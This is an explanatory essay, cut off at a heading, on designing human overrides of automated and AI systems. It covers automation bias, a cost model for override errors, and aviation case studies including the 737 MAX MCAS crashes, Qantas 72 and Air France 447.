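# Human override of AI systems: when to design for it, who should hold it, and what it does to safety

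## What a human override is and when it should help

A human override is a built-in way for a person to reject, correct, take over from or stop an automated system. People use one when they disconnect an autopilot, rewrite a radiology report that software drafted, or press the red button beside an escalator. Overrides are much older than artificial intelligence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

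Defenders of human override see it as a planned defence against errors that no designer foresaw. Critics say it brings human error back into a process meant to remove it, or leaves someone to take the blame for a failure that nobody could have stopped in the time available. Who is right about a given system depends on how often the machine fails, how well people notice its failures, and how much harm each kind of mistake does, all of which one can at least try to estimate.

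Researchers usually treat override as one half of human oversight, the other half being monitoring. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. To prevent harm, people need both the power to intervene and enough understanding of what the monitoring shows to use that power.

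### Four kinds of override

A veto lets a person refuse a machine's proposed action before the machine carries it out. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a warehouse system that decides to reorder goods. A clerk reviews the order before it goes to the supplier and can change the quantity or timing. A veto works only if the machine waits, so it adds a delay in every case, including the great majority where the machine was right.

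Correction happens after the machine has produced its result, as when a radiologist fixes the errors in an AI-written report for one patient. It only works if somebody can still undo the result's effect, so it is easy with a document but almost useless after a collision.

In a takeover, a person takes control of a process while it keeps running. In Herrmann's example, a driver sees that her self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree, and steers it herself. Takeover demands the most from the person, who must immediately do the machine's job from whatever position the machine has reached.

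An emergency stop halts the process without replacing it. It requires the least skill of the four, but it needs a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the system without causing new harm. An escalator reaches a safe state in about a second, but an aircraft in flight cannot reach one quickly. In a chemical plant, as Perez notes, an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in sequence.

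Herrmann distinguishes emergency stops from interventions, which change the machine's behaviour for a limited time and then hand control back. His example is the automatic brake in a lorry. Cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in close and trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the brake assistant off near junctions, and some of them forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would prevent the unwanted braking without the risk of leaving the assistant off. Herrmann also observes that people avoid a stop that forces a slow and costly restart, and let a doubtful process continue. The overseer doesn't have to do everything alone, and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists both stopping the system and calling in others, such as developers, who can repair it.

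### Judging the person and the machine together

Human override should be judged by the results that the person and the machine produce together, as a joint human-AI system. A careless supervisor can make a very good model perform worse than it would alone, and a mediocre model can be safe if its supervisor knows its weak spots. Gaube and colleagues describe increasingly demanding standards of success. The lowest is handover, in which a person takes control when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the machine keeps running normally, and the person has to notice bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The highest standard is synergy, in which the pair outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone.

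*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) reports mixed evidence on whether people meet these standards. It also relays a more basic doubt about whether human experts are a sensible safeguard, since organisations adopt many AI systems because they expect them to make better decisions than human experts. In one of the positive findings it cites, accuracy on certain tasks rose when people could choose only among options the system had proposed.

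A supervisor can fail to override the machine when it is wrong (a missed override) or override it when it is right (a wrongful override). Psychologists have studied a tendency behind each error.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or rely on its lack of an alert despite other available evidence, causes missed overrides. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. A pilot using autopilot may also let the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter is in plain view. Jovchevski and colleagues count an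 error as automation bias only if the person could have consulted contrary evidence. When an analyst gets a few seconds for each case and could not reasonably have checked, they blame the resulting errors on wrongful use of the system.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, and it produces wrongful overrides. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people were especially likely to avoid a statistical forecaster after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. But research summarised in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also found "algorithm appreciation" in some cases, where people followed identical advice more readily when it came from an algorithm. The same body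 of research found that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field, which complicates the usual practice of giving them the override.

### The case for a safety valve

Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, point out that an automated system acts on a model of the world and cannot detect whether that model fits its actual situation, so its actions can be exactly right for the modelled situation and disastrous in the real one. Better programming does not remove this limit, and the argument for building in a human override starts from it. They trace the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. Their main case is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a flight-control program called MCAS responded correctly to a steep climb that existed only in a sensor's faulty reading.

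Designers can add a second sensor, or a rule for the case that has just gone wrong, which helps with failures somebody has thought of. But the new rule becomes part of the model, and it can also fail to fit the world. Somebody outside the model therefore has to recognise when the machine's behaviour does not suit the situation and redirect it.

A person outside the system may still be unable to override it effectively. Dekker and Woods name obstacles in their paper's title. Automation is "strong" when it has authority to act on its own, and "silent" when people cannot easily see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. They add that automation is often difficult to direct, so the crew can see the trouble and still have no smooth way to make the machine do something else. They want ways to redirect a system without taking full manual control, because that becomes harder, and sometimes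 impossible, as automation takes on more of the work.

An override of this kind serves resilience, the ability of a system to keep working, or to fail safely and recover, when something happens that its designers did not foresee. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile launch to be false. *Human Says No* reports that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from a rare high-altitude cloud formation above North Dakota as a launch. No one had designed the filtering software to handle that cloud formation. The story shows that such rescues happen, but it is little evidence of how often, because cases in which a person distrusts a correct warning are seldom used to argue for overrides.

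### What automation does to the rescuer

A human override depends on a person, and automation affects that person. Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, four decades before Dekker and Woods wrote. She observed that a designer who automates because people are unreliable still leaves those people the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

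Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. Yet operators are asked to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more than ordinary skill. They also need to understand what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build up that understanding, but someone who must act at once doesn't have time to do so.

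Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

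Bainbridge's strongest point is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the job, a human supervisor has no clear standard for deciding which of its decisions are acceptable. She called judging them "an impossible task". The supervisor cannot check each step either, because the computer works faster and weighs more factors than any person can follow.

She still saw a role for human intervention, depending on how fast a failure unfolds and what stopping would cost. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Operators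 who may have to intervene need regular hands-on control or simulator practice, along with training in general strategies, because instructors can't simulate unforeseen faults. Because the most successful automation rarely needs human intervention, it may need the largest investment in operator training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which looks back on her paper, repeats that supervisors without skill would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover.

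Bainbridge's argument is strongest against takeover. An emergency stop avoids much of the lost-skill problem, though someone still has to pay attention.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, raised a more recent objection to the safety-valve argument itself in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. If a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive operational data, he wrote, there is little reason to expect a single operator under extreme time pressure to do better. He imagines soldiers who know only that a reported threat involves a white van. They see one and have to judge it by its movements, its timing and what else is nearby. If those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle build them into a model; otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue.

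Santoro's essay argues its case without measuring soldiers or models, and its dilemma doesn't cover every case. A cue can be systematic and still reach only the person, by radio or through a window, because nobody connected it to the machine. Santoro partly allows for this, since his objection is to an operator who has no more information than the system. A person can also help without solving a novel problem, by recognizing that it is novel and stopping, if stopping is safe, which it may not be in combat.

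Santoro rejects the last-second veto but would keep people involved through something close to an emergency stop. Commanders would decide in advance how many missed threats to accept to reduce the number of civilians wrongly targeted. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, but would no longer second-guess single decisions under fire.

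### Counting both kinds of error

An ordinary comparison of expected costs shows when an override is worth having. Let e be the machine's error rate, h the share of its errors that people correct, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Let M be the cost of an error that stays uncorrected, and W the cost of a wrongful override. An override lowers the expected loss when

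e·h·M > (1 − e)·f·W

The left side is the loss that people avert on average, and the right side is the loss they add. Someone who spots a mistake but replaces it with a different one has not corrected it, so that case does not count towards h.

Suppose people catch half of the machine's errors and wrongly override one correct output in twenty, so that h is 0.5 and f is 0.05, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. These values are illustrative; measured values come from experiments on clinicians and others. In 1,000 cases, a machine that is wrong 10% of the time makes 100 errors and produces 900 correct outputs. People correct 50 of the errors but spoil 45 of the correct outputs, which leaves 95 errors. The total error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%, which is a small gain for the amount of supervision involved.

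Suppose a better machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, or 2%. The same people correct 10 of its 20 errors but spoil 49 of its 980 correct outputs. That leaves 59 errors, or 5.9%, nearly three times as many as the machine would make alone. The people catch errors and spoil correct outputs at the same rates as before, but they now have fewer errors to catch and far more correct outputs to spoil. With these values of h and f, and if missed errors and spoiled outputs are equally harmful, override does more harm than good once the machine's error rate drops below about 9%.

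Costs are rarely equal, however. If an uncorrected error costs 20 times as much as a wrongful override, errors by the machine with a 2% error rate cost 0.40 W per case without an override. The override reduces the total cost to 0.249 W, with 0.20 W from uncorrected errors and 0.049 W from wrongful overrides.

| Machine's error rate | Cost of an uncorrected error | Expected loss per case, machine alone | Expected loss per case, with override |
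|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | equal to W | 0.100 W | 0.095 W |
| 2% | equal to W | 0.020 W | 0.059 W |
| 2% | 20 times W | 0.400 W | 0.249 W |

At a 2% error rate, a general power to override the machine's decisions breaks even when an uncorrected error is 4.9 times as harmful as a wrongful override. At a 0.1% error rate, the error must be about 100 times as harmful. The more accurate the machine, the higher this ratio must be before the power does more good than harm.

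The average error rate doesn't show the cases that worry Dekker and Woods. A machine that errs in 2% of cases overall may err in half of the cases of some unusual type. Within that type, with h and f as before and equal loss per error, overrides avert ten times as much loss as they add. This favours tying overrides to a trigger, meaning evidence or a signal sufficient to justify one, over inviting people to second-guess everything. It depends on people recognising the unusual type when they meet it, which Santoro doubts they can do.

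Both h and f also depend on how readily the overseer steps in. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until they seem to warrant stepping in. An overseer who acts on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs, so a change in willingness to step in alone tends to move h and f in the same direction. The overseer needs better information, more time or more skill to raise h without raising f.

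Trust also affects h and f. Bainbridge noted that people do not closely watch automation that has long worked acceptably, so a long run of good results lowers h. If h falls to 0.1 and f to 0.005 in the last row of the table, the loss with override rises to about 0.365 W, and most of the benefit disappears even though wrongful overrides become rare. After one conspicuous failure, people may instead distrust the system and override it too often, as the work of Dietvorst and colleagues suggests. If f jumps to 0.20 while h stays at 0.5, the loss is 0.396 W, hardly better than with no override. A trial in the first month, when staff are alert and the machine is unfamiliar, may therefore be a poor guide to how well override will work in the third year.

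Another shortcut is to multiply failure rates. Radpour (2026, *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*) argues that an imperfect AI system can still make a laboratory safer as a second check on its staff. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, Radpour calculates the chance that both miss a given hazard as 20% times 30%, or 6%. If the researcher is tired and spots only half, the chance rises to 15%.

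Multiplying the two miss rates works only if the errors are independent, so that the researcher is no more likely to miss a hazard when the assistant has missed it. Deference makes her more likely to miss it. If she misses half of the hazards that the assistant has missed, joint failure rises from 6% to 15%. If she checks only what the assistant flags, she misses everything it misses, which is 30%, compared with the 20% she missed working alone. A shared source of information has a similar effect, since a person and a program that read the same broken gauge tend to make errors at the same time. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind and names uncritical deference as a cause, but expects errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits. The engine-fire study casts doubt on this, because the automation there was also only advising. The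 multiplication also leaves out false alarms, which Radpour treats as mere friction. That amounts to setting W near zero, which would be a serious mistake when a false alarm stops a train or aborts a landing.

### Four questions about any override

The formula assumes that somebody is able and entitled to act. Perez breaks that assumption into four questions. What can be stopped, at what point, how quickly, and with what harm from the stop itself? Who may stop it, and over whose objection? What evidence is enough to justify the stop? Whose knowledge counts in judging whether that evidence exists, a specialist's or anyone's? He wrote the questions for emergency stops, but they apply equally to a veto, a correction or a takeover.

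The answers affect h and f. A person who needs ten seconds to respond but has only three corrects nothing, however skilled, so h is zero. It is also zero when an engineer sees the fault but lacks override authority, the recognised power to act on it, unless someone who has that authority listens in time. Requiring less evidence for an override raises both h and f. If only the machine's maker has the knowledge that counts, everyone else's observations may arrive too late to matter.

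The escalator is Perez's simplest case, and all four answers look favourable. The button stops the steps, anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and recognising it takes no expertise. Yet on 27 February 2026, at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat as the steps ran on. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 in the morning, and McCluskey died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly can also injure riders, because the steps halt at once. A locked cover would prevent some of those injuries, but it would also keep a passer-by who wanted to help from stopping the steps.

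## Airliner flight controls: can the pilot overrule the computer?

Airline pilots who switch off an automated system have to take over its work, unlike someone who presses an escalator's emergency stop button. How far pilots can override the flight computers while those are still running depends partly on the aircraft's manufacturer.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus builds limits into its flight controls that pilots cannot exceed in normal operation. If a pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back, the computers stop raising the nose before the wing stalls, meaning it loses the smooth airflow that holds the aircraft up. Boeing's traditional design warns pilots and makes the controls heavier near the edge of safe flight, but pilots can still exceed the limits by pushing or pulling hard enough.

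*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls these "hard" and "soft" limits and reprints a summary of both philosophies from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The first item on Boeing's list gives the pilot final authority over the aircraft. Airbus also wants automation not to interfere with the pilot's inputs within the normal range of flight, unless safety makes it absolutely necessary.

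A hard limit protects the aircraft from a frightened or disoriented pilot. It also helps a competent one, who can pull fully back to avoid a mountain without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. Its drawback is that it stops the pilot in the rare emergency where exceeding the limit would be right, such as when damaging the airframe is the only way to avoid hitting the ground. It can also stop the pilot when the computers are working from false data, because the limit is then in the wrong place. A soft limit leaves the pilot free to act in both situations, but also free to stall or overstress a sound aircraft. In terms of the earlier formula, a hard limit reduces both wrongful and rightful overrides to zero.

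Kahn and colleagues conclude that either philosophy works if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. They cite both manufacturers' good safety records, which make it unlikely that either approach greatly reduces safety. These records can't show which approach is better, because the two fleets also differ in many other ways.

### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Certification rules did not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser (the small horizontal wing at the tail) to push the nose down. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing also needed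 MCAS to make the MAX similar enough to the older 737 that pilots would not need simulator training for it.

MCAS operated only in manual flight, with the wing flaps retracted and a high reading for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single sensor stuck on a high reading was enough to trigger it.

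Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns, which moved the stabiliser back. Using the switches also reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again if the sensor still read high five seconds later. If a pilot trimmed back too briefly, the stabiliser ended up further nose-down after each cycle. KNKT lists three ways pilots could prevent this. They could stop using the trim switches altogether, because MCAS would not repeat without a reset. They could hold the switches long enough to undo the whole movement each time. Or they could use a pair of cut-out switches to disconnect the electric trim, and then move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

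Pilots can usually override a Boeing limit by pulling harder on the column, but this did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling. Pulling could hold the nose up for a while, but the stabiliser kept moving in the nose-down direction.

Boeing did not tell airline pilots about MCAS in either the flight crew manuals or the training. The aircraft's certified design included an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that had the first crash, had not chosen that option.

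### The three-second assumption

In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on the pilots to counter an unwanted MCAS activation. It expected them to notice the trim wheel turning or the flight path changing, pull back on the control column, and use the trim to relieve the force. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed they would respond within three seconds.

That assumption affected how much of the system anyone tested. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moves about 0.8 degrees in three seconds, so Boeing assumed a pilot would step in long before it reached 2.5 and saw no need to try the full low-speed movement in a simulator. Nor did it simulate a failed sensor and the false warnings that would follow. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse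 than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim each one out.

Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second-lowest of four levels. A rating of "hazardous" would have required a formal analysis of component failures, alone and in combination, and KNKT believes this could have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor. Boeing examined MCAS less closely because of an override that existed mainly as an assumption about pilots. In terms of the earlier formula, Boeing set h, the share of errors that people correct, close to one without measuring it.

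### The same aircraft on two days

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening with 182 passengers. A third pilot, an off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX, sat in the cockpit's spare seat.

The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft left the ground and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. While he looked down for the checklist, the third pilot told him the aircraft was diving. The first officer reported that the column was heavy, and after three automatic nose-down movements he said it was too heavy to hold. The captain decided the fault was a runaway stabiliser, which has its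 own memorised procedure, and turned off the electric trim with the cut-out switches. When he turned it back on a few minutes later, the nose-down movements returned almost at once. He cut it out again, and the crew used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019) credited the third pilot with saving the plane. According to two people familiar with the investigation, he had diagnosed the fault and told the crew how to disable it. KNKT's final report, published seven months later, states that he noticed the dive and the captain identified the runaway stabiliser. The official account is better documented, and the third pilot is still important in it because he was watching the flight path when the captain was not.

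With the column shaking and several warnings showing, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, more than seventy times the assumed three seconds. That assumption was reasonable for a reflex, since pilots on both this flight and the next pulled back on the heavy column within two or three seconds.

After landing, the captain logged a warning light and the disagreement between the instruments. He did not log the stick shaker or his use of the cut-out switches, and someone returned the switches to normal. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. The captain mentioned in a separate electronic report that the trim had run in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

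A different crew had taken off in the aircraft at 6:20 as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker started again, and once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain had the flaps lowered, which stopped MCAS for a time, but the crew later retracted them. The recorder timeline in KNKT's report shows that MCAS activated 21 times over about the next five minutes, and each time the crew countered with nose-up trim. While the captain kept the aircraft in the air, his first officer was looking for and then reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not deal with the trim, and answering an air traffic controller who gave them eight heading instructions.

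The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without telling him how much trimming it had taken to hold altitude. The first officer trimmed in bursts of one to four seconds against nose-down pushes that lasted up to eight seconds. He ended up pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed effort. When he said the aircraft was flying down, the captain, busy on the radio, answered that it was okay. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the handover, killing all 189 people on board.

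KNKT gives several reasons why this crew fared worse. The earlier captain had discussed the aircraft's recent faults with an engineer before departure, which KNKT thinks may have helped him identify the problem. The cockpit recorder on flight 610 picked up no such discussion. The first officer on flight 610 was slow to find the checklist, and his training records noted difficulty with aircraft handling. The investigators could not establish why his captain never mentioned trimming the aircraft. One possibility they raise is that the captain did it so automatically that he was barely aware of it. If so, his skill at trimming kept the aircraft flying, but it also meant that neither pilot noticed the clue they needed.

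### Why the cut-out did not save the Ethiopian crew

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA directed pilots to the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, notes that Boeing had given all 737 MAX operators information about MCAS four months before the second crash, that of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The Ethiopian crew therefore had a warning that neither Lion Air crew had received. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, Ethiopia's investigators concluded that the pilots knew about the directive.

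On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. The NTSB thinks a bird probably struck the left sensor. The stick shaker came on, and MCAS began pushing the nose down after the autopilot disconnected. The crew trimmed the nose back up, but only part of the way. After the second activation, the first officer suggested using the stabiliser trim cut-out switches, and the captain agreed. They made that decision far sooner than the Lion Air crew that survived.

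The cut-out switches worked, according to recorder data described in AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*. A further automatic command did not move the stabiliser, as expected with the electric trim disconnected. But the cut-out left the stabiliser tilted well towards nose-down. It also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, because the same motor served both. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that the pilots could then trim only with the hand wheel.

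The pilots could not turn the trim wheel. The engines had stayed at take-off thrust, the aircraft was going very fast, and the pilots were pulling back hard to hold the nose up. The speed and the pull both increased the air loads that the wheel had to overcome to move the stabiliser. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* draws on the cockpit transcript, in which both pilots strain at the wheel and remark that it isn't working. According to KNKT's summary of the early findings, the recorder showed four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser. The last came shortly before the crash. An automatic command could move the stabiliser only with the electric trim on, so somebody had apparently reconnected it, most likely to try to trim the nose up. All 157 people on board died.

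The cut-out was an emergency stop that did not return the aircraft to a safe state. It stopped the computer from moving the trim but left the existing nose-down trim in place, and at that speed two people were not strong enough to reverse it. The crew on the Bali flight could still handle the aircraft after using the cut-out because they had repeatedly trimmed the nose back up first.

The official investigators disagree about how much of this was due to the crew. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing and called the dive unrecoverable, and that the French and US agencies criticised it harshly. The NTSB argued that pilots following the procedure would have used electric trim to reduce the forces before disconnecting it. It also objected that too little of the report dealt with the crew's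 performance, including the thrust they left on. The critics are probably right that trimming first would have kept the aircraft flyable. The order of the steps was therefore critical, but a pilot who didn't know how heavy the wheel could become had little reason to think so. Kahn and colleagues recount that the NTSB itself had found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

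### What changed before the MAX flew again

In a statement on KNKT's report, Boeing said MCAS would now activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would keep its total movement small enough for a pilot to overcome with the control column alone. Boeing also revised the crew manuals and pilot training. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, it required simulator training, which MCAS had originally helped Boeing avoid.

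Comparing two sensors guards against the kind of failure that had occurred twice, and Dekker and Woods expect such a fix to do no more than that. The other two changes work whatever sets MCAS off. It can no longer keep pushing the nose further down after each correction, and a pilot can keep control by pulling back, without diagnosing the fault. These changes restored the soft limit that pilots expect of a Boeing.

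### Qantas 72: a hard limit acting on false data

Airbus's hard limits depend on sensors too. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers filtered out such spikes by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in its 2011 final report that a second spike arriving just as that period ended could get past this filter. The computers then responded to a stall that wasn't happening and pitched the nose down sharply, twice within three minutes. This threw people against the cabin ceiling and injured more than a hundred.

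The captain pulled back on his sidestick and at first got no response. Pulling harder would not have helped, because the sidestick only sent inputs to the computers that were pushing the nose down. The false command ended within seconds, and he regained control. The crew diverted and landed safely, and Airbus redesigned the filter.

This aircraft had three sources of data, whereas MCAS had relied on one, but a false value still got through. People survived because the false command was brief and the aircraft had thousands of feet to lose. The same fault near the ground could have been fatal under a hard limit. That risk has to be weighed against the stalls that Airbus's limits have prevented, which don't appear in accident reports.

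### Air France 447: when the limits disappear

Airbus's limits apply in full only in normal operation. If the computers lose data they need, they switch to a simpler mode with fewer protections, and pilots can then stall the aircraft.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The airspeed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls dropped to a mode without the hard limit against stalling. France's accident investigation agency found in its final report that the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, slowing the aircraft until it stalled, and that the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

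The aircraft was intact, and for some time the crew could have recovered by lowering the nose. They had full authority over it but lacked a clear picture of what it was doing. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but it stopped whenever the measured speed became too low for the system to accept as valid, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, even though that was the correct action. Kahn and colleagues describe a flurry of other alerts that made the situation very hard to recognise. They also relay the concern that Airbus's protective approach had left pilots too dependent on automation and short of the skills they suddenly needed.

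On Qantas 72, the computers ignored the pilot's correct inputs for a few seconds. On Air France 447, they stopped protecting against pilot error when it was most likely. Manufacturers could address this loss of protection by keeping some protection in every mode. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012), a report on a pilots' union safety forum, quotes the Airbus test pilot Terry Lutz as expecting future designs to do that even after failures of the hydraulics, electrics or flight controls. Asked about a big red button that would make the aircraft recover by itself, Lutz replied that testing it in every fringe case would be very difficult.

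Training could also address the problem. At the same forum, David Woods said that he and other researchers had urged in the mid-1990s that pilots practise more non-routine situations, including cascading failures, and that the industry still had not taken the advice seriously. An audience member complained that airlines expect crews to rescue a flight with manual skills but normally require them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. Bainbridge had described the same problem in 1983. Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot, wanted pilots to fly by hand what the automatic system had just flown, so that they would know the pitch attitudes when it disengaged.

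### The rescues that nobody counts

These cases may make pilots look worse at overriding automation than they are, because investigators choose their cases by outcome. A crash leads to an inquiry lasting a year or more, but when a crew disconnects a system, flies by hand and lands, the only record may be a line in a maintenance log. Woods told the forum that people are a "hidden source of resilience" in air transport that becomes visible mainly when systems fail.

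The flight from Bali shows how easily a rescue can go unrecorded. Under Indonesian rules it was a serious incident, which the airline had to report to KNKT. But the captain's message left out the stick shaker, the cut-out and the difficulty in controlling the aircraft, so the duty manager who read it took it for an everyday technical problem. If the engineers had happened to find the bad sensor that night, there would probably have been no public account of the crew's success. A successful override is also evidence of a fault, and the lack of a full report kept that evidence from the next crew, who needed it most.

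KNKT's report includes a small sample of the incidents that accident records miss. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018, not including Flight 610, on which the stick shaker activated. Of these, 27 were on 737s. The crew returned to the departure airport in 21 cases, diverted in three, and continued to their destination in five, including the flight from Bali. Boeing could not determine what the crew decided in the remaining case. One of the crews that continued pulled the circuit breaker to silence the shaker on the affected side.

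Pilots carried on safely through a stall warning on at least 29 flights, most of them little known outside the airlines. This is weak evidence of skill. A false stick shaker is noisy and distracting but doesn't move the aircraft, and most of these crews didn't also have to counter a system like MCAS. The list also doesn't show how many of them would have been just as safe doing nothing. Unneeded overrides that end harmlessly go unrecorded too, so accident files undercount both rightful and wrongful overrides. Estimating the rate of either requires data from ordinary flights, with interventions counted whether or not anything went wrong.

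### Flying with fewer pilots

The uncounted rescues matter in judging a proposal to have fewer pilots at the controls. Under what European regulators call extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested away from the controls. Single-pilot operations would leave only one pilot on board for the whole flight. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study it had commissioned, which concluded that with current cockpits nobody could adequately show the cruise arrangement to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The risks it identified included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, a colleague being groggy when woken in an emergency, and having no second person to check for errors.

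The accidents partly support that last concern. On the flight from Bali, one pilot held the column, one worked on the problem and one saw the dive. A single pilot would have had to work through the checklist and watch the flight path alone. Air France 447 got into trouble while its captain was resting, during the part of the flight when the proposal would leave one pilot at the controls.

But that flight had two pilots at the controls throughout and a third in the cockpit for most of the descent, and none of them identified the stall. On Lion Air 610, each of the two pilots was absorbed in a separate task. An extra person makes a correct override more likely only if that person is free to watch and the pilot flying hears what they have seen. In a cockpit designed for one pilot, better automation could take over some of the checking if it does not depend on the same sensors as the automation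 that flies the plane.

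## Collision avoidance: when the machine's command takes priority

The strongest case for limiting human override comes from emergencies in which two crews must coordinate within seconds. A pilot who wrongly rejects a flight computer's output usually endangers one aircraft, but when two airliners are about to collide, a pilot who rejects the machine's command can also make the other crew's correct response useless.

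Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for this emergency. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance as the last of several layers of protection. Flight planning and air traffic controllers should keep aircraft well apart. If they fail, TCAS acts mostly in the final minute before a potential collision. The United States required such systems on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

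### One aircraft climbs, the other descends

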